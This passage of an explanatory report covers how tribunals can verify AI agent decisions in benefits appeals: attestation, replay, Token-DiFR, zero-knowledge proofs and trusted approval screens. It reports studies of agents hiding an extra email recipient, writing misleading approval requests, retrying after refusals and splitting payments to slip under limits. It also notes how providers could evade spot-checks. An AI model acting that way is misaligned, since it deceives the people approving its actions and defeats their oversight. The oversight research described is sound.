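The chip makers' position is reasonable for the customer they had in mind, a company that rents a server and wants protection from other tenants, intruders and the cloud provider's software. That customer still has to trust the cloud provider not to tamper with the hardware. If the benefits agency runs the TEE in its own data centre, however, the party that the chip makers assume to be trustworthy is the agency under review.

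A standard attestation identifies a genuine processor but not the building where it is, so an operator can host the work on a machine it physically controls and still present a valid attestation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found a wider set of tools to be similarly dependent on the operator. It rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI systems in use. Fifteen had a technical basis in commercial products, but were ready to use only if the organisation deploying the system cooperated.

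Several projects now try to prove who manages a machine. Rezabek and colleagues link the processor's attestation to a second one from a separate security chip that the cloud provider has certified. AMD offers signing keys tied to a particular cloud company, and Intel has a scheme in which a machine's owner vouches for it with a signature. In Sakurai's version, an organisation issues a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages, and a reviewer compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. An attestation signed with a key stolen from another processor fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the other processor's identifier.

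These schemes protect against an outsider who passes off a machine at home as one in a guarded data centre, but not against the organisation that signs the certificate. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with access to that organisation's machines. If the agency certified its own servers, the tribunal would learn only that the agency had physically controlled them.

The agency should therefore rent the machine from a company with no stake in its decisions, and agree with the tribunal in advance on which processors are acceptable. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and revenue from tampering with a customer's server than it could gain. That is plausible for a benefits appeal. Apple takes further precautions with the servers it builds for its own data centres. It photographs the components before sealing each server, and an outside observer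 monitors the checks when the servers arrive.

The argument from reputation is weaker when the cloud company also provides the model. Google, for example, builds Gemini and serves it from its own data centres. A provider that quietly substituted a cheaper model would have a motive to forge the attestation and physical access to the machine. A tribunal that suspected this would need the model to run on somebody else's premises, or a proof that requires no trusted hardware.

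## Checking the computation by rerunning it or proving it

To replay a decision, the reviewer loads the model's weights on a machine that the party under suspicion doesn't control, supplies the recorded input and settings, and compares the new output with the recorded one. An agent usually calls the model several times in one case, so she should replay each call from its own recorded input. If she instead restarted the agent in June, its tools would return June's data, and the outcome could change even though the model was the same.

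Replay needs no special hardware, but a difference between the two outputs doesn't prove that anybody cheated.

### Why an honest rerun can give different text

The software around a language model picks each token using a score for every candidate and some random numbers. The recorded seed reproduces the random numbers, but the scores may differ slightly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s first.

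A GPU splits long sums into pieces in a way that depends on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests are in the same batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, these differences can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen3 model with random sampling turned off and got 80 different outputs. In a smaller test in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs matched the first run token for token.

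Engineers can remove much of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), the open-source inference program SGLang has adopted them. The reviewer can then check whether the two outputs are equal, which is how *EigenAI* (2026) settles disputes. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced results exactly, without using slower settings, by emulating several NVIDIA GPUs in software. Exact replay works only if somebody recorded the right details of the original run, so an agency that wants it has to arrange it before the first appeal.

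### Comparing outputs with a tolerance

Most services don't offer exact replay. Karvonen and colleagues therefore designed Token-DiFR, published in November 2025, to tolerate rounding. It relies on a common sampling method in which the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The check works like this:

1. The provider generates the answer with a seed that the reviewer knows.
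2. The reviewer feeds the input and the finished answer into her own copy of the model. One pass gives her the scores at every position, which is faster than generating the text again.
3. At each position, she recreates the random numbers from the seed, adds them to the scores and finds the token that her copy would have picked.
4. She subtracts the total for the provider's token from the total for her own. If both picked the same token, the result is zero.
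5. She caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. She sets the threshold beforehand from runs that she knows to be honest.

The gap in step 4 is

δ = (s(v) + T·g(v)) − (s(p) + T·g(p))

where s is a token's score, g its random number, T the temperature (the setting that controls how much randomness counts), v the reviewer's token and p the provider's. Since she uses the provider's own text as context throughout, one early difference doesn't spoil the comparison of later tokens.

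Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million output tokens for each set-up. In honest runs, the provider and the reviewer picked the same token over 98% of the time. They then introduced faults, such as 4-bit compression, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Compression makes a model cheaper to run but usually a little worse, so a provider has a motive to use it secretly.

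Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of faulty batches caught against the share of honest batches wrongly flagged, here counting only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. A test that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

Smaller faults took more text to detect. When the provider compressed only the model's working memory to 8 bits, the test typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. It did not detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on the 30-billion-parameter model when the honest runs came from a mix of GPUs, but it did within a few thousand tokens when the reviewer used the same hardware and software as the provider.

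A single benefits decision of 300 tokens could be enough to expose a heavily compressed model. For most checks, Karvonen and colleagues suggest 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, or 17 to 33 such decisions, and the result then applies to the whole batch. An agent that returns only "granted" or "refused" produces about one token per case. Suppose the recorded decision is "refused", and the reviewer's copy gives "granted" a total of 8.31 and "refused" 8.29. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.02. If the totals were 11.2 and 8.3, she would have good reason to suspect the record is wrong, though she should first check how large the gaps get in honest runs.

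### Who can do the rerun

The reviewer needs the exact weights, or somebody she trusts who has them. A newer version or a compressed copy of the model won't do. If the agency uses an open model, it can keep a copy and publish its hash, and the tribunal can then run the model itself. The provider of a closed model won't normally hand over the weights. It could do the rerun itself, which would help a claimant who suspects the agency of altering the record, but not one who suspects the provider. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes running the full-precision reference model inside a trusted execution environment, so that the reviewer trusts the hardware instead of the provider.

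The provider also has to disclose its seed and sampling procedure. If it doesn't, anyone with the weights can still test requests made at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could serve the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. They also didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check.

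### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A provider can make later checks more sensitive by saving some of the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least.

Storing each value with its position would take six bytes. TOPLOC instead finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores its 128 coefficients at two bytes each, and each fingerprint takes 258 bytes in total. To check a fingerprint, the reviewer runs the model over the recorded text in one pass, finds the 128 largest values herself and compares them with the fingerprint, using thresholds that allow for rounding. A 300-token decision needs ten fingerprints, so the agency's 40,000 decisions would need about 103 megabytes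 a year.

In Ong and colleagues' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed thresholds missed smaller deviations such as compression, although a classifier trained on the same fingerprints detected 4-bit compression. Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC.

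Karvonen and colleagues point out a serious gap in fingerprints. A fingerprint shows that the model produces those internal values when it processes a given text, but not that the model generated the text. An official could type "refused", run the genuine model over the finished file and store a genuine fingerprint. Combining fingerprints with Token-DiFR closes this gap, because the seed determines almost every token the model should have picked.

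### Tests that need only the public interface

A reviewer without the weights or the provider's help can test the service by sending it questions. In model equality testing, developed by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, she collects many answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models statistically incompatible with the published weights.

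Newer tests need even less access to the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a reseller with the official service, without needing the model's weights. *AgentProv* (2026) repeatedly offers a model several equivalent tools, such as three email services, and compares how often it picks each one.

Such tests work better on some models than others. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier detected 8-bit compression of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an AUC of 0.99, but scored 0.45 on the 8-billion-parameter version, no better than guessing.

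Even a clear result supports only a limited conclusion. *KBF* (2026), which describes another of these tests, treats a failed test as showing that the service was inconsistent with the reference under the tested conditions, which may have an innocent cause such as different settings. The test also examines the service as it is when the test is run. If the claimant's lawyer runs one in June, she learns almost nothing about which model refused the claim in March.

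### What a zero-knowledge proof of inference establishes

Kroll and colleagues proposed a scheme for secret decision rules, and a provider can apply it to a model's weights. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights and, for a given decision, proves that a model with those weights produces the decision's output from its input. The reviewer then doesn't have to trust the provider or its hardware.

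To prove that a model was run correctly, the prover rewrites it in whole-number arithmetic, because proofs work on exact equations, and records every intermediate value. Most of the computation is multiplying large grids of numbers, and each number in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20. In each round the checker supplies a random number and the prover must give a consistent answer. A prover that started with a false total would almost certainly fail. For operations that are hard to write as equations, the prover shows that each pair of input and output it used appears in a published table.

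*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer's computation separately and links the proofs, so that the output of one layer has to be the input of the next. A reviewer who checks all the proofs learns nothing about the weights or the internal values. The provider still sees the prompt, as in any ordinary service.

Such a proof doesn't show when the provider did the computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes its guarantee as possession of a valid record of the computation, whichever machine produced it. The agency can therefore fix the weights, input, seed and output in March, for instance with timestamped commitments, and wait until June to have proofs made for only the refusals that people contest.

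### What proofs cost

Proofs used to be far too slow for checking a model's computation. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. That estimate assumed a separate proof for each token, whereas newer systems prove the whole text at once.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Anthropic released FlashProve the same month. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó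 un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

The table also includes a lightweight protocol that Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. They reran an older system, zkLLM, on the same computer for comparison. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) warn that published performance figures aren't directly comparable because the systems differ in security level, input length and numerical precision.

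| System | Date | Model | Hardware | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, rerun by Anchuri and colleagues | March 2026 | Llama-2-7B | RTX 3090 | 388.3 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s |
| Lightweight protocol of Anchuri and colleagues | March 2026 | Llama-2-7B | RTX 3090 | 5.8 ms for the commitment | about 3.4 MB | 12.44 ms |
| Wang's NanoZK | July 2026 | GPT-2 Small | GPU (projected) | about 14 min | about 83 kB | about 6 min |
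| *Seal, Then Sample* | September 2026 | Llama-2-70B, 5 of 163 parts proved | Server with 2 TB of memory | 13.9 h, mostly for running the integer model | 4.34 MiB | 46.3 s |
| FlashProve, reported by Help Net Security | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB | 17 s |
| Solberg's Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |

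Wang projected the NanoZK figures from smaller tests. The FlashProve time is an average because the system proves requests in batches of 24.

Proving a computation still takes much more computing time than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and FlashProve needs roughly 72 to 94 times the GPU time of an ordinary server. But running the model costs so little that the agency could probably afford the proofs. Solberg puts a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, or $2,560 a year for 40,000 claims with one model call each. Storing those proofs would take about 5.7 terabytes.

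The restrictions are a bigger obstacle than the price. Sable and FlashProve prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, so the agency would have to use that version for its real decisions. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token first as the original did at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary stored replies matched FlashProve's version at every position. An honest agency that had used the ordinary model could therefore be unable to prove that a refusal really came from that model.

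By default, FlashProve checks one token, the top-ranked continuation of a text of up to 1,024 tokens. That would suit an agent that answers in one word, but a claim form, three payslips and the agency's instructions may well exceed the length limit. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random sampling, and Solberg tested it on texts of up to 16,384 tokens. However, its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, and the agency would produce that many in six months if it proved every claim. Sable is therefore meant for open models, where the reviewer could also use replay. Unlike replay, Sable lets her check the result on one processor core, without the weights.

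### The guarantee that cheaper protocols give up

Making a commitment in the lightweight protocol is about 67,000 times faster than generating a zkLLM proof on the same computer, because the protocol checks only a small part of the computation. The provider runs the model and commits to its internal values with a Merkle tree. The reviewer picks one output value at random, and the provider reveals it along with the weights and previous-layer values used to compute it. The reviewer recomputes the value, then picks one of its inputs at random and repeats the check until she reaches the original input.

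This gives up full soundness, the guarantee that a false output has only a negligible chance of passing. It still protects well against a provider that runs a different model, because that model's internal values will differ in many places. The check distinguished the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the base version, and attempts to forge matching values failed on all of the roughly 3.5 million paths tested.

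But if a provider alters a single value in a layer of N values, one random path catches the change with a probability of at most 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 values, the width of Llama-2-7B's main layers, that is about 0.02%. The reviewer would need about 12,300 independent paths for a 95% chance of catching the change. The protocol also reveals some of the weights. It could suit a regulator who suspects a provider of routinely serving a cheaper model, but it is much less useful to a single claimant who suspects that somebody tampered with her case.

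Other systems also reduce the work of checking by testing only samples, which lets some falsified computation go undetected. The Llama-2-70B run in *Seal, Then Sample* proved 5 of 163 parts. If those parts were chosen at random, a provider that falsified one of the 163 would escape detection 97% of the time. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass.

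### What a match shows about the refused claim

If the tribunal reruns the computation behind the refusal, or checks a proof of it, and the result matches, it knows that this model gives this output on this recorded input. That may answer the claimant's complaint if she suspected that an official had overruled the model and blamed the software.

Like an attestation, a match doesn't show that the payslips were genuine. Song explicitly excludes the truth of what outside tools return.

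A match also doesn't show that the record includes everything the model saw. If the model also saw a fraud flag that the record omits, a rerun without the flag could still end in "refused", because a one-word answer can easily match by accident. A long answer is better evidence. If 300 tokens of text match under the recorded seed, the model probably had the same input, since a missing document would usually have changed some of the wording. Even a long match doesn't help if the agency doctored the input and then ran the model on it to produce a matching output. The tribunal therefore has to compare the recorded input with the storage service's hashes, and it must separately decide whether the refusal was lawful.

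A mismatch may mean that the agency lost a standing instruction or recorded the wrong model version. The reviewer should rule out such errors before she accuses anyone of altering the output.

Replay also lets the reviewer test what influenced the decision, which neither the agent's explanation nor a proof of the original run can establish. For example, she can change only the claimant's address from foreign to domestic and run each version with ten different seeds. If the model refuses nine times with the foreign address and once with the domestic one, the address affects the decision, whatever reasons the agent gave.

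### Choosing a method

| Who holds the weights | Whom the reviewer distrusts | What she has to check | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, because the model is open | The agency or the company serving the model | One or a few decisions | Replay with the recorded seed |
| Anyone | The company serving the model | A year's decisions | Token-DiFR on a random sample, with stored fingerprints for small deviations |
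| Only the provider | The agency, but not the provider | A few decisions | Replay by the provider |
| Only the provider | The provider | A few important decisions | A zero-knowledge proof, if the provider serves a model that it can prove |
| Only the provider | The provider, but not the hardware's maker or host | Every decision | Attestation, which is much cheaper than proofs |
| Only the provider, which won't cooperate | The provider | The service as it runs today | Query-only tests |

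An agency that is still choosing its system can make these checks easier by using an open model that is good enough for the work. If it keeps the weights, inputs and random seeds, a tribunal could rerun any refusal on a rented GPU. With a closed model, the contract should state how long the provider will keep each version and who may request a rerun. If the provider has deleted the version that made the decision by the time of an appeal, nobody can rerun the decision or produce a new proof of it.

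## What the human operator sees before approving an action

Replays and proofs check a decision after the agency has acted on it. To stop a wrong payment before the money leaves, an operator can make the agent wait for an official's approval. The official can check only what the screen displays, so a reviewer who later finds "approved" in the log can't conclude from this that the official checked anything else about the payment.

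### Requests that the agent writes

An agent that is about to delete 300 case files might ask a caseworker to approve "Tidy old files". If she clicks yes, she is relying on the agent's own report, and such reports are often inaccurate. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a set of design rules for the software that runs agents, warns that a model can give a calm explanation for a dangerous command. It requires the software to display its own warning above the agent's words.

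Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested how much approval decisions depend on who writes the request. In one case, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the agent adds a hidden second recipient. The agent's request for approval mentions only the boss. A second version of the request, which trusted software builds from the email command itself, lists both addresses. The researchers showed both versions to 15 language models, because some products now let a model approve actions. All 15 approved the agent's version and refused the other. Across 23 harmful actions, the models refused 30% of the time when they saw the agent's version and 98% of the time when they saw the trusted version. They also refused 16% of harmless requests in the trusted version, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text.

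People benefit less from seeing exact values. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the forbidden actions, while those who also saw the exact values approved 43%.

### Approvals tied to exact values

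Kodathala and colleagues also built a system that ties each approval to one exact action. In the benefits case, it would work like this:

1. The agent asks a gateway, which runs on a machine the agent can't control, to make a payment.
2. The gateway stores the request in a standard form and hashes all its values, including the payee and the amount.
3. It builds a screen from the stored request and shows it on the caseworker's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
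4. If she approves, her phone signs a value that combines the hash with an identifier for this approval and a random number.
5. The gateway checks the signature and carries out the stored request once. If the agent resubmits the request with a different amount, the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses it.

European payment law already requires much the same for online payments. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires the payment company to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it. The company must also protect the displayed information from tampering. The EU is replacing the directive behind these rules, but The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that most of the new provisions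 won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

Software for building agents often allows an action to be changed after a person has approved it. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten such products and found that this was possible in four of the eight approval mechanisms where they could test it. None of the products appeared to create an approval record that an outsider could verify.

### One payment on two screens

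Suppose the claimant wins her appeal and the agency owes her £1,240, but a forged letter in her file has led the agent to use the wrong bank account.

| | Screen written by the agent | Screen built from the payment request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Pay the claimant her arrears" | Send one payment |
| Amount | "The sum the tribunal awarded" | £1,240.00 |
| Payee | "Her bank account" | Account ending 9032, never paid before. The claimant's file lists an account ending 4417 |
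| Records affected | Not mentioned | Replaces the account number on her file |
| If the agent changes the amount to £12,400 after approval | The approval may still count | The gateway refuses the payment |
| What a later reviewer has | A record that somebody approved a sentence | A signed approval of this payee and amount, which she can compare with the bank's record |

The caseworker couldn't have noticed the wrong account on the agent's screen. If she approved the payment on the other screen, which showed a warning, the reviewer can ask why she ignored it.

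That assumes the warning really appeared. The phone signs the hash without displaying the values it represents, and the caseworker reads those values on a page that the gateway supplies. The signature proves that her phone signed the hash for this payment, but a dishonest gateway could have shown her a different payment. If the agency runs the gateway, the reviewer also needs evidence of which software the gateway was running, such as an attestation.

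The agent's explanation can also undo the benefit of a trusted screen. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes the agent's text whenever it is visible. Attacks with a false description succeeded 54% of the time, whether or not the screen also showed the trusted values. When the researchers removed the explanation, the rate fell to 5%. The test involved no real people, but the result is a good reason to hide the agent's explanation until the caseworker asks for it.

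### Accurate values that mean little to the reader

Most caseworkers can't judge an account number unless the screen compares it with the number on file. Checking the payee's name can also help. According to The Paypers, payment companies in the euro area have had to offer this check on euro transfers since October 2025.

Computer commands are harder to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The operator sees the exact command, and it looks routine, but the script it starts could do almost anything. The study found that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the 290 problem reports it analysed.

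An approval request may be easy to read and still not show what is wrong with the action. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and several steps later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal. The user would have to know how the agent made the file to see that sending it breaks the instruction.

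Hossain and colleagues built software that tracks which data went into each file and adds a sentence to the approval screen, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the supporting log entries. Volunteers who saw this screen approved 24% of the forbidden actions, compared with 33% for volunteers who had the same facts in a chronological log. With only 20 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The sentence didn't help when the violation depended on several intermediate steps. In a separate test, the software detected 107 of 120 violations, so some dangerous requests would have reached the screen without a warning.

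The agency could instead use a second model to explain each command in plain language. This is easier to arrange, but the caseworker would again be relying on a model's account of the action. The second model may misread the command or be misled by false text that the agent included in it. If it is the same model as the agent, or works from the agent's notes, it may well repeat the agent's mistake.

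Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured a similar kind of translation, in which a model read the descriptions of 120 tools and assigned each to categories such as spending or deleting. In a simulation, rules that blocked a category failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to it. When the model classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, it gave five of them different action labels across runs.

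Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could make people less careful, and they haven't yet tested whether people notice such errors. A plain-language summary still helps a caseworker who can't read commands. It should name the model that wrote it and appear beside the exact values, so a reviewer can later check whether the summary matched them.

### How carefully people read requests

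People pay less attention when they have to answer many requests, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they do refuse things when they stop to read. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

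Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

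Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful with their own work. But the drop during long sessions is worrying for an agency whose caseworkers would answer such requests all day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Showing people more detail doesn't reliably make them more careful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read a list of an agent's steps with summaries in between. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. People who missed defects were often highly confident, and some saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

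A reviewer should therefore look at the circumstances of an approval, such as how long it took and how many came before it. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 33 seconds with the linked sentence and 39 with the log. If the caseworker approved the £1,240 payment two seconds after the screen appeared, and it was her ninetieth approval that morning, the record of her approval is weak evidence that she checked the account.

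### Ways to ask less often

At 33 seconds per request, approving all 26 logged steps of 40,000 claims would take about 9,500 hours a year, compared with about 370 hours for approving one step per claim.

The agency could ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends putting the check before such an action, because approval after a payment comes too late. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that the screen should also show whether the user can reverse the action. But the agency would no longer review the smaller steps, which can add up to something harmful, as with the invoices. Refusing a request also may not stop the agent. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests and then watched the agent try another route.

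The operator can also set limits in advance, for example by allowing payments of up to £200 to accounts already on file. The operator then no longer judges individual cases, and people often set the limits too wide. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that let the agent run any script in languages such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. An agent can also get around a limit on single payments by splitting £1,000 into five payments of £200. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, splitting always succeeded when the system had no limit on the total, and never when it had one.

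Setting rules in advance may make people less strict. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who approved each action individually blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task, while people who first wrote their own rules blocked 40%. The second group set 81% of their rules to "ask", and when the assistant asked about an action beyond its task, they approved it 67% of the time. Yan added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

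Grouping similar actions lets the caseworker approve 200 payments at once, but she is unlikely to read all 200 lines. The European payment rules allow batch approval and tie the authentication code to the total amount and the specified payees. This wording leaves a gap, because someone could move £500 from one payee to another in the same batch without changing the total or the payees. An agency should have its caseworkers sign a hash of the complete list, including the amount for each payee.

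The agency could also let the agent act and check a random sample afterwards. If 1% of payments are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the money has already gone by then, and most of the people affected won't be in the sample, so sampling best suits small, reversible actions.

### What different people need to see

Shi and DiFranzo argue that one record rarely serves everybody. A full log may expose private data, while a short summary may omit what somebody needs to dispute a decision. They propose separate views that all carry the same identifier for the action. For the £1,240 payment, these could be:

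| Person | What the view should contain |
|---|---|
| Operator | The payee, the amount, the warning about the new account, and whether anyone has already referred the case to a supervisor |
| Developer | The full sequence of calls, with errors and the state of the system at each step |
| Auditor | The permissions and rules in force, the source of each value, and the signed approval |
| Claimant | What the agent did in her case, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible, and how to get it corrected |

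The claimant didn't deploy the agent and may not know that one was involved. Without the identifier, she would struggle to tell the agency which action she is disputing. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described the tools an agent could use, but only six clearly described a check before a consequential action, and one described a way to challenge what an agent had done. One person did most of the classification, and the systems may have controls that their documentation doesn't mention.

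Only four of the 63 clearly described a checker that was independent of the agent. The word "verified" on an approval screen may therefore mean only that the agent checked its own work. Shi and DiFranzo want documentation to state who or what did the check, what evidence it used, how that evidence differed from the agent's, and what happens if the check fails. An approval screen can give this information in two sentences: "The bank compared the claimant's name with the holder of account 9032 and found no match. The payment is on hold."

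## Sharing evidence while keeping data and models confidential

The tribunal hearing the claimant's appeal needs the agency's records of her case. The agency can't hand over its whole log, because the log also contains other people's payslips and records that reveal how the agency looks for fraud. A model's provider has its own reasons for withholding the weights.

| Material | Who shouldn't get it | What they could do with it |
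|---|---|---|
| Personal data, such as payslips and dates of birth | Anyone who isn't working on the case | Embarrass or defraud the claimant |
| Secret rules, such as warning signs of fraud | Applicants | Write a claim that avoids them |
| The model's weights | Competitors and thieves | Copy the model |
| Security details, such as gaps in monitoring | Attackers, and the AI systems under monitoring | Avoid detection |
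| The reviewer's test questions | The operator and the provider | Prepare the model for the test |

Reviewers also need to keep their test cases confidential. If a provider knew which 500 made-up claims an auditor was going to submit, it could train the model to decide those 500 correctly.

### Why a full log is a risk

Anyone who steals a full log, or persuades a court to open it, may get far more than the case requires. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and argued that users' chats might show ChatGPT reproducing them. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users with no part in the lawsuit had asked it to delete. OpenAI normally erased those within 30 days. Its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September.

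In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the dispute. Wang rejected the objection in December, pointing out that the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of chats in storage, that OpenAI would remove identifying details, and that a court order limited who could read what remained in the sample.

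Removing names may not keep people's data confidential. In 2006, AOL published the searches of about 650,000 people under numbers instead of names, and the New York Times traced one number to a woman in Georgia. A benefits file that lists an employer, a salary and three children would probably be easier to trace.

The orders also show why an organisation should keep logs, since nobody can search deleted chats for evidence. The agency therefore needs records that it can open for one case without opening the others, and eventually erase.

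### Revealing part of a record

If the log contains a single hash of the whole record, the tribunal has to see the whole record to check any of it. In selective disclosure, the recorder commits to each field separately, so the agency can later reveal only some of them. Suppose the record of the refusal has six fields: the claimant's name, her date of birth, her partner's name, the income the agent counted, the income limit and the decision.

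1. For each field, the recorder picks a new random number, the opening key, which engineers often call a salt. It computes the commitment C = H(opening key, field name, value).
2. It hashes the six commitments together and puts the result in the log.
3. At the appeal, the agency gives the tribunal the income, the limit and the decision, with their opening keys. For the other three fields it gives only the commitments.
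4. The tribunal recomputes the commitments for the three fields it can read, adds the other three, hashes all six and compares the result with the log.

The agency can't change the income in June without the check failing, and the tribunal learns nothing about the partner. Because each commitment includes the field's name, the agency also can't present the income limit as the claimant's income.

If the log held a bare hash of the claimant's date of birth, anyone who obtained the log could find the date by guessing, just as they could a one-word decision. A century has about 36,500 days, and a laptop that computes a million hashes a second would try them all in about 0.04 seconds. A secret 128-bit opening key gives each date 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible commitments. A machine that tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all for one date.

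The recorder can easily undo this protection. Storing an opening key next to the hash of a date of birth, as websites usually do with a password's salt, lets anyone try the 36,500 dates again. Each field also needs its own key, because otherwise the tribunal would receive the key to the date of birth along with the income and could work out the date.

The agency has to decide how to divide a record before writing it. If the recorder makes one commitment to the model's entire input, the agency must later reveal all of that text or none of it. Each separate commitment, whether to a document or to a line of the claim form, adds only 32 bytes. Free text is harder to divide sensibly because a model's written reasoning could mention the claimant's partner in any sentence.

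The agency chooses what to reveal. It could reveal the income and the limit but withhold a field showing that the agent had counted a one-off bonus as regular pay. The log should therefore list the names of all the fields so that the tribunal can ask for any that were withheld. SD-JWT, an IETF format for digital credentials, instead allows decoy commitments that hide the number of fields. This is useful for someone showing a digital identity card in a shop, but it would make an appeal harder.

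Sometimes the reviewer needs a fact about a value but not the value itself. For example, the agency could give an outside auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the committed income was above the committed limit, without disclosing the income.

### Sealed logs and split keys

Commitments prevent the agency from changing the data, but somebody still has to store the data. The agency can encrypt each claim's records and give copies to others. If only the agency holds the decryption keys, it can obstruct an appeal by saying it lost them. An ombudsman who held them alone could read everyone's file.

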